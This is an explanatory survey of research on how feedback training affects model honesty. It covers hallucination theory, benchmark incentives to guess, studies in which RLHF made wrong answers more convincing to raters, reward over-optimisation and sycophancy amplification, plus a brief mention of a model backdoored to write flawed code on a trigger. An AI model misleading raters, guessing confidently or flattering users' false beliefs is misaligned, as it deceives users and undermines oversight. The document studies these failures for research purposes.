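In 2023, OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability the model gave to each answer with how often such answers were correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

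The formula for the ideal result of RLHF suggests why. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right in 70% of such cases. The reward model also scores A 1 point higher because A is more likely to be right. With β at 0.5, training raises the probability of A to about 95%. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model's probabilities, which now reflect the reward scores, overstate its accuracy.

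This loss of calibration does not by itself make a model dishonest. Chatbot users don't usually see the model's probabilities, and it might still tell them in words that it is unsure. The GPT-4 results do not measure how well the model expressed its confidence in conversation.

### Why models invent facts

Good calibration can lead to errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that a well-calibrated pretrained model would produce some false statements even if its training text contained no errors. Their proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of judging whether statements are true.

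In that task, a judge sees a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random errors, and has to decide which are valid. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

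Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's total probability for the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern a model could learn. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If someone's birthday does not appear in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, and its error rate when judging dates is close to one half. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100% when the model writes one.

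The likelihood loss tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability in total, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict its training text badly and have a high loss.

Kalai and colleagues also estimated how common these errors should be for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that when many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms from the 20%, which would total about 2 percentage points plus δ with 100 million training examples.

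This strengthens the supporters' first premise. The likelihood loss does not distinguish a true statement from a plausible false one, and it also rewards a model for spreading probability over plausible guesses about facts the model has had little chance to learn.

However, the result applies to pretrained models, and later training can change their behaviour. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never invent anything if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know". It would still be badly calibrated by their measure, because its answers would not match the distribution of the training text. A decline in this kind of calibration after feedback training can be harmless or even desirable. Trust depends more on whether the model answers when it is likely to be right and abstains when it isn't.

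Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which are the errors that TruthfulQA tests. A model learns these errors because they appear often in its training text, which usually contains the corrections too. But the model may never have had the information it needs to answer a question about an obscure fact. InstructGPT's higher TruthfulQA scores therefore do not establish that it would have been more honest when asked for a birthday it did not know.

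Supervised fine-tuning may make this second problem worse. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new information first lowered the rate of invented answers but later raised it. The later rise fits Schulman's argument that imitation can teach a model to guess.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that invented facts persist partly because of how developers test their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains invented details.

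Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model admits when it doesn't know and scores 60. The second always guesses and scores about 64, but makes about 36 false statements. A developer who selects models by accuracy would choose the second.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this, by the same rule as in Goldberg's scoring scheme. Kalai and colleagues start from the confidence t that a model should need before it answers, and set the penalty at t/(1 − t) points:

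| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

One proposal is for benchmarks to state in each question how confident a model should be before it answers. Without that threshold, the question doesn't determine how cautious the model should be, because the best level of caution depends on the use.

This criticism applies more to automatic grading than to human raters. A rater who recognises that an answer is wrong can prefer an honest admission of uncertainty, but a program that awards 1 point for a correct result and 0 for anything else scores both the same. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often uses such programs, so it may directly encourage guessing unless developers also give credit for abstaining.

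Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score under right-or-wrong grading. They did not train models under different grading rules to measure how much of the problem this explains. Their account also allows for other causes, including raters who prefer confident answers.

### How newer models handle not knowing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added measurements to the theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many about obscure details. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate on these questions than its later GPT-5-mini, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But o4-mini is less trustworthy, because it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

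Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for errors. The models abstained more often as the required confidence rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right; at 9, it means fewer than 90%.

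In a simple check, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty above zero. The models therefore did not fully use the information their answers contained about their uncertainty when they answered directly. Kalai and colleagues ran the models with default settings and did not intend the experiment as a controlled comparison between companies.

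Models can do much better when a question gives a clearer sign that they should abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, published in 2026, reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe. The prompt explicitly allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species, but 33.6% of the 11,399 replies assigned the invented species to a category anyway. The share of correct replies ranged from 8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 99.5% for GPT-5-nano, with GPT-5 at 97.5% and Grok 4 at 96%.

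This test has a similar weakness to Li and colleagues' ethics test, because the same reply is always correct. A model that answered "NA" to every question would score perfectly but be useless to a microbiologist. The test also requires only one kind of self-knowledge, recognising that a name is unfamiliar. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did this well but were overconfident on SimpleQA, where the questions concern real people and events and a model may half-remember the answer.

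Better search tools should reduce the number of questions a model cannot answer, but models will still need to abstain sometimes. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, some questions have no answer that a model of any size could find.

These newer tests measure finished models, whose developers combined human comparisons with AI judges, automatically checked tasks and other methods, so none of the tests isolates the effect of human preferences. Most of the 57 models in the microbe test had presumably received some form of feedback training, yet their error rates covered almost the entire possible range. Whether a model admits ignorance seems to depend much more on what its developers chose to reward than on whether they used feedback at all.

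## Can raters tell a correct answer from a convincing one?

Feedback training rewards convincing errors whenever raters mistake them for correct answers. Wen and colleagues measured how often this happens by having people judge answers from models before and after RLHF, using tasks with known solutions. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that RLHF can make errors more convincing, but a later re-examination found serious problems with its training set-up.

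### Higher approval without higher accuracy

In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of about 34 per problem.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third reward model. In a pilot, raters had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward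 and human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements.

In the reading task, 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had 3 minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. In the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

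| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. In the first setting, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

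Error rates rose for 71% of raters in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible or lazy raters do not explain the result. The programming raters also spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The raters' comments suggest that the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before RLHF, but were more consistent afterwards, with invented evidence that looked relevant. One argument was that open-access journals would bring publishers more money. It used made-up economic figures as support, and the rater gave those figures as a reason for agreeing.

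The programs became harder to read after RLHF, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of them, but passed every test the rater wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing.

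### A re-examination of the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the AI conference ICLR. When they reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they also found that their trained models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

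The likely reason is that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the language model. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the questions. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive. This fits the original accuracy figures of about 52% before RLHF and 50% after it, which are close to what guessing between two options would give.

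The researchers then gave both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model write its argument before its answer. This time, accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer within the length limit, which the model often failed to do early in training. But guessing would have scored at most about 50%, so the model must also have got better at answering the questions.

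To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories and the reward model without access to the story, but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore seems to explain most of the improvement to 72%, while the slight fall in the original experiment also depended on the older model or its prompts.

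The re-examination covered only one of the three settings, and the researchers changed the model and the prompts together. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would have found the repaired model's errors easier to spot. Even if the errors were just as hard to spot, greater accuracy would reduce the harm. For example, if raters accepted 70% of wrong answers from both models, they would accept a wrong answer on 35% of questions from a model with 50% accuracy, and on about 20% from one with 72% accuracy.

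For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues checked the data but did not retrain a model. The code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but most were complete, so missing information is less likely to explain this result than the reading results. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters also work with incomplete information and the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never described the restriction. Readers could not have learned of it from the appendix to the original paper, which lists what each model received. The list doesn't mention the story even for the language model,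 which did receive part of it.

The response is partly persuasive about the reward model. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the raters had three. But a rater can still look up a quotation in that time, which a reward model can't do without the story. The weaknesses of human raters also don't justify withholding most of the story from the model that has to answer.

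The human results still support a narrower claim. When answers are rewarded without a way to check the facts, training can make wrong answers more convincing, and raters with limited time will accept more of them. Lang and colleagues predicted this kind of failure for raters who see only part of a system's work. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give both models the text they need. The re-examination suggests that the same kind of training can make a model considerably more accurate when the evidence is available.

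### Confident wording hides errors

Raters can miss errors even when training has not made a model's answers more persuasive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

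The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. The bias was particularly clear in the cautious answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in these than in normally worded answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more. If raters with this bias compared the two styles on accuracy alone, they would tend to prefer the normally worded answers, even though those were less accurate.

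Complex language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

A factual error may also have little effect on an answer's overall rating even when raters notice it. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark ten kinds of error and another to rate the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source text did. If raters treat "I don't know" as a refusal, ratings like these encourage a model to guess, much as benchmarks do when they give no credit for abstaining.

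One remedy is to ask raters about accuracy separately, but their general impression of an answer can affect that judgement too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

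Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all the answers. Good answers may also sound more assured, so this does not show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. The researchers called this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. Cohere's Command 52B was less assertive at the same level of quality, so a model does not have to sound certain for raters to like it.

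Hosking and colleagues used crowdworkers and gave no set criteria to those who rated overall quality. They expect trained raters with the right incentives to do better, but Wen and colleagues' raters had practice and bonuses and still accepted many wrong answers.

### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

Developers might also ask raters to explain their choices, to learn whether accuracy mattered to them, but research on "choice blindness" suggests that these explanations may be unreliable. In the original experiments, psychologists asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

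*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this method to chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from the Anthropic dataset that Li and colleagues used. For half of the pairs, they then saw a single answer on a new page and were asked to explain why they had preferred it. Four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. But many of them had not simply adopted the other answer. Wu sorted the explanations by which answer they described:

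| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

For example, one participant preferred an answer that used the planet Venus to explain Lucifer's title "morning star". On the next page, they praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it stated that Lucifer was a planet.

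The swaps came after participants had chosen, so they did not make any recorded preference wrong. Participants also had to rely on memory, because the page showed only one answer and did not say whether it had been A or B. Rating software, by contrast, often keeps both answers on the screen. The study therefore reveals little about whether raters can identify the more accurate answer. It suggests that many preferences are weak, and that an explanation written afterwards may not give the real reason for a choice. This is less of a problem for corrections, because others can check whether an edit made the text more accurate without knowing why the rater made it.

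Wu argues that unstable preferences also damage training. To estimate the damage, Wu randomly reversed some of the preferences in the dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 30% of the preferences reversed, a smaller reward model still matched raters' preferences in more than 61% of test comparisons. But the average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected answers had already halved when about 16% were reversed. For a larger reward model, the difference halved at about 33%.

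The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the scores can move closer together without changing order. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2 points. If 20% of the choices are then reversed at random, A wins

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 73%

of the comparisons, and the gap shrinks to about 1 point. A still has the higher score, so training still favours it, but less strongly. Developers can compensate for this with more comparisons and a smaller β, but neither helps against a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for confident wording.

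Replacing people with AI judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Wu had 15 models choose between two answers and give their reasons, then told each model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the rest accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time. Most models may have caught the false claim by checking the reasons they had just written. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost never accepted the claim.

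The models were much easier to sway by disagreeing with them. Wu correctly stated which answer a model had chosen, but insisted that the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. The 13 models with valid results gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. An AI judge normally makes a single judgement without anyone arguing with it, so this does not measure its accuracy in that role. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the result suggests that developers should not treat an AI judge's agreement as independent confirmation after a person has argued with it.

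### What helps raters find errors

None of these studies varied the time limit alone, so they don't show whether raters mainly need more time. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) set no time limit in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where raters at OpenAI looked for flaws in summaries of long passages. Some summaries contained a flaw that another rater had deliberately made hard to notice, and the raters looking for flaws found it only 27% of the time.

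When raters also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, they found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, and the task did not take noticeably longer. The criticisms also changed their general opinion of the summaries. Raters working alone found fault with 54% of model-written summaries and gave them an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With the criticisms, they found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

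Some of the additional criticisms were invalid. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the criticisms valid when raters worked alone and 71% when raters had help, but raters with help made more criticisms. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Help therefore added roughly one invalid criticism for every two valid ones.

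Saunders and colleagues also tried showing raters the quotations that the criticisms relied on. This saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting wording that a criticism shared with the passage saved almost as much time. Pointing raters to the source may therefore help them check a suspected error faster without leading them to suspect more errors.

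Raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers, which is also a different task from finding flaws in one. The researchers had first tried to help raters compare answers. Criticisms written by people significantly improved the raters' accuracy, but the improvement from criticisms written by a model was small enough to be due to chance. They stopped this work because detecting an effect required too much data.

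OpenAI later trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in computer programs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Raters often struggle to tell whether a criticism is right, so contractors first inserted a subtle bug into each program and then rated criticisms of the program. Because they knew of at least one problem that a good critic should find, they could reward criticism that was accurate as well as convincing. Training without the inserted bugs produced a much worse critic by the researchers' automatic measures.

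CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did on their own. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers thought the contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they lacked specialist knowledge and some bugs were very hard to find. More time and better tools would probably help with only some of these problems.

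The critic also made more complaints that were trivial or false. Contractors who used it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They made fewer unfounded complaints than the critic alone, but more than contractors without help. McAleese and colleagues could make the critic more or less cautious, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

Another test used ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Second raters working without the critic gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the critic's benefit, because contractors reviewed only answers where it had reported a problem,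 but it still shows that ordinary rating had let many poor answers through.

Both studies measured whether raters noticed more problems, but neither trained a model on the improved judgements to see whether the model became more accurate. McAleese and colleagues point out that it might not, because a critic can introduce new biases while removing some human ones. Unlike one rater's oversight, a critic's blind spot could lead every rater who relies on the critic to make the same mistake.

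A detector that reads a model's internal activity might flag wrong answers to raters, however convincing those answers are. Wen and colleagues tested one. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a certain trigger, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model. The RLHF-trained model may not have represented its mistakes as mistakes, which would have left the detector with nothing to find. If so, raters would still need a way to check the answer itself.

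## What happens when approval is optimised harder?

Raters' mistakes affect a language model's answers through the reward model's scores, and developers choose how strongly to optimise for those scores. They can optimise harder by lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, or by selecting the highest-scoring answer from a larger set. Because the scores don't match quality exactly, they can keep rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Harder optimisation can also magnify a small bias in what raters like, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user.

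### Higher scores, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on their Reddit summaries. They trained a series of language models against an early version of their reward model, each with a different β, and asked raters to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the raters liked the summaries less. Eventually, people were less likely to choose the summaries that the reward model scored higher.

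The reward model had learned from a limited number of comparisons between a fairly narrow range of summaries. As optimisation pushed the language model's summaries away from that range, the scores became less and less informative.

The raters in this experiment could see that the summaries had become worse. This kind of over-optimisation lowers human approval, so developers can detect it by collecting new ratings.

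### A formula for the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human judgements would have been very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

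They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Best-of-n selection leaves it alone: the model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In both cases the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model by the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n this can be calculated directly:

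KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10. The gold score, set to zero for the original model, followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score. Both are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, but their β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

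For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold score peaks at

d = a / (2b), where it equals a² / (4b)

The gain disappears entirely at twice the distance at which it peaks. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gain would disappear at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers. With these values, a developer who chose from a few hundred answers instead of 147 would lose very little. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1).

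The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it on up to 60,000, and its predictions held beyond the range they had used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores stayed more reliable under harder optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for how the number of comparisons affects the results, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes this as a gap in their work.

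Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more. It started with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers also expected that the curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not.

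### Why the score turns against quality

Random error in the proxy would explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy predicts. If the proxy equals the gold score plus noise, the highest proxy scores come partly from quality and partly from noise. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy, on average. But it still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score falls.

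Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers are better throughout those comparisons, the proxy learns that length is good, and optimisation then produces answers so long that more length no longer helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where models wrote very long answers to requests that called for short ones.

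Gao and colleagues also calculated how much fresh comparisons might help if developers split the same distance into k equal stages and retrained the reward model before each. Assuming that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, the gold score for reinforcement learning rises by b·d·ln k. The formula would also make the best achievable score k times as high. The score cannot keep growing with k indefinitely, and the researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages.

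None of this covers mistakes that raters share, because the gold score stands for what raters would say and so measures their approval. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, between the raters' labels and what people actually intend, which their experiment leaves out.

### What the KL penalty does and doesn't prevent

Over-optimisation grows with distance from the original model, so Gao and colleagues tested whether penalising that distance would help. They trained models with several penalty weights. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty thus had the same effect as stopping training early, and the researchers left it out of their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

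A plausible reason is that the penalty applies equally to any change in an answer's probability, whether the answer is better than the old ones or merely exploits the reward model. A developer who sets β well can stop near the peak, but finding the peak requires judgements from outside the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied this and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, although a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

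Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Strictly limiting how far a model can move from its starting point may therefore prevent the strangest answers but still leave the model the crudest ways of raising its score.

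### Raters slightly prefer agreement

Enough long-windedness annoys people, but sycophancy may not, because the person judging the answer may enjoy being agreed with. Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

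Later models showed the same problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which a simple statement of the user's opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time.

To see whether human feedback could be a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those differences. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

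Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so flattery was unlikely to outweigh everything else.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether optimisation would magnify this preference. They used Claude 2's reward model, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. As reinforcement learning progressed, the language model being trained gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers instead used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another language model, some forms of sycophancy declined. The first language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning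 began, which suggests that pretraining or supervised fine-tuning contributed.

They then added a user request for the truth to the start of each conversation that the same reward model scored. Selecting answers by these scores produced less sycophantic ones. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores reflected.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher with the reward model than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 sycophantic answers for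 each misconception, so these figures describe a bad case and don't measure how often this happens in general.

The crowdworkers were also judging someone else's belief, so their errors seem to come more from failing to distinguish truth from persuasive writing than from wanting flattery.

### How a slight preference grows

The mixed results from Claude 2 raise the question of when optimisation increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an answer from the formula for ideal RLHF, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z. They use β for the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β when β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β as the weight, their theorem is

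P_new(agree) − P_old(agree) = Cov_old(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The prompt contains a false belief, and A is 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Cov_old is the covariance across the old model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over those answers. Optimisation increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

The proof is to subtract the old probability of agreement from the new one. The new probability is the old model's average of A·exp(r/β), divided by Z, and the old probability is the average of A. Their difference is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, all divided by Z. The numerator is, by definition, the covariance of A and exp(r/β).

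Suppose the old model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 1 point more than every correction. If β is 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1), or about 0.361, and Z is 0.3e + 0.7, or about 1.515. Agreement rises by 0.361/1.515, or about 24 percentage points, to 54%. The table gives the results for both signs of the score difference and two penalty weights.

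| Which answers score 1 point higher | Before RLHF | β = 1 | β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the false belief | 30% | 54% | 90% |
| Correction | 30% | 14% | 2% |

Stronger optimisation makes a model much more or much less sycophantic, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased.

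It also shows how a mild bias can matter. If raters pick the agreeing answer 56% of the time, an advantage of 6 percentage points, the score gap is only 0.24. That gap would raise agreement from 30% to 35% with β at 1, and to 83% with β at 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model which starts out almost never agreeing with falsehoods has little agreement to amplify. This protection weakens as approval is optimised harder, that is, as β falls. If the old model agrees 1% of the time and agreement scores 1 point higher, the share rises to 2.7% with β at 1 and to 17% with β at 1/3.

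Average scores can also mislead. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the 5% that are exceptionally charming score 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.25 points. Light optimisation (β = 4) lowers their share of all answers from 30% to 27%, but harder optimisation (β = 1) raises it to 57%, because it favours the charming answers much more strongly. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

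### From the raters' choices to the score

The scores come from comparisons, so Shapira and colleagues also asked what rater behaviour makes agreement score higher. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters accurately, agreement scores higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correction are positive.

Counting wins would give a different result from averaging log-odds. Suppose raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins most pairs, but its average log-odds is (9 × 0.20 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.28, so corrections score higher. A few falsehoods that almost everybody rejects can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

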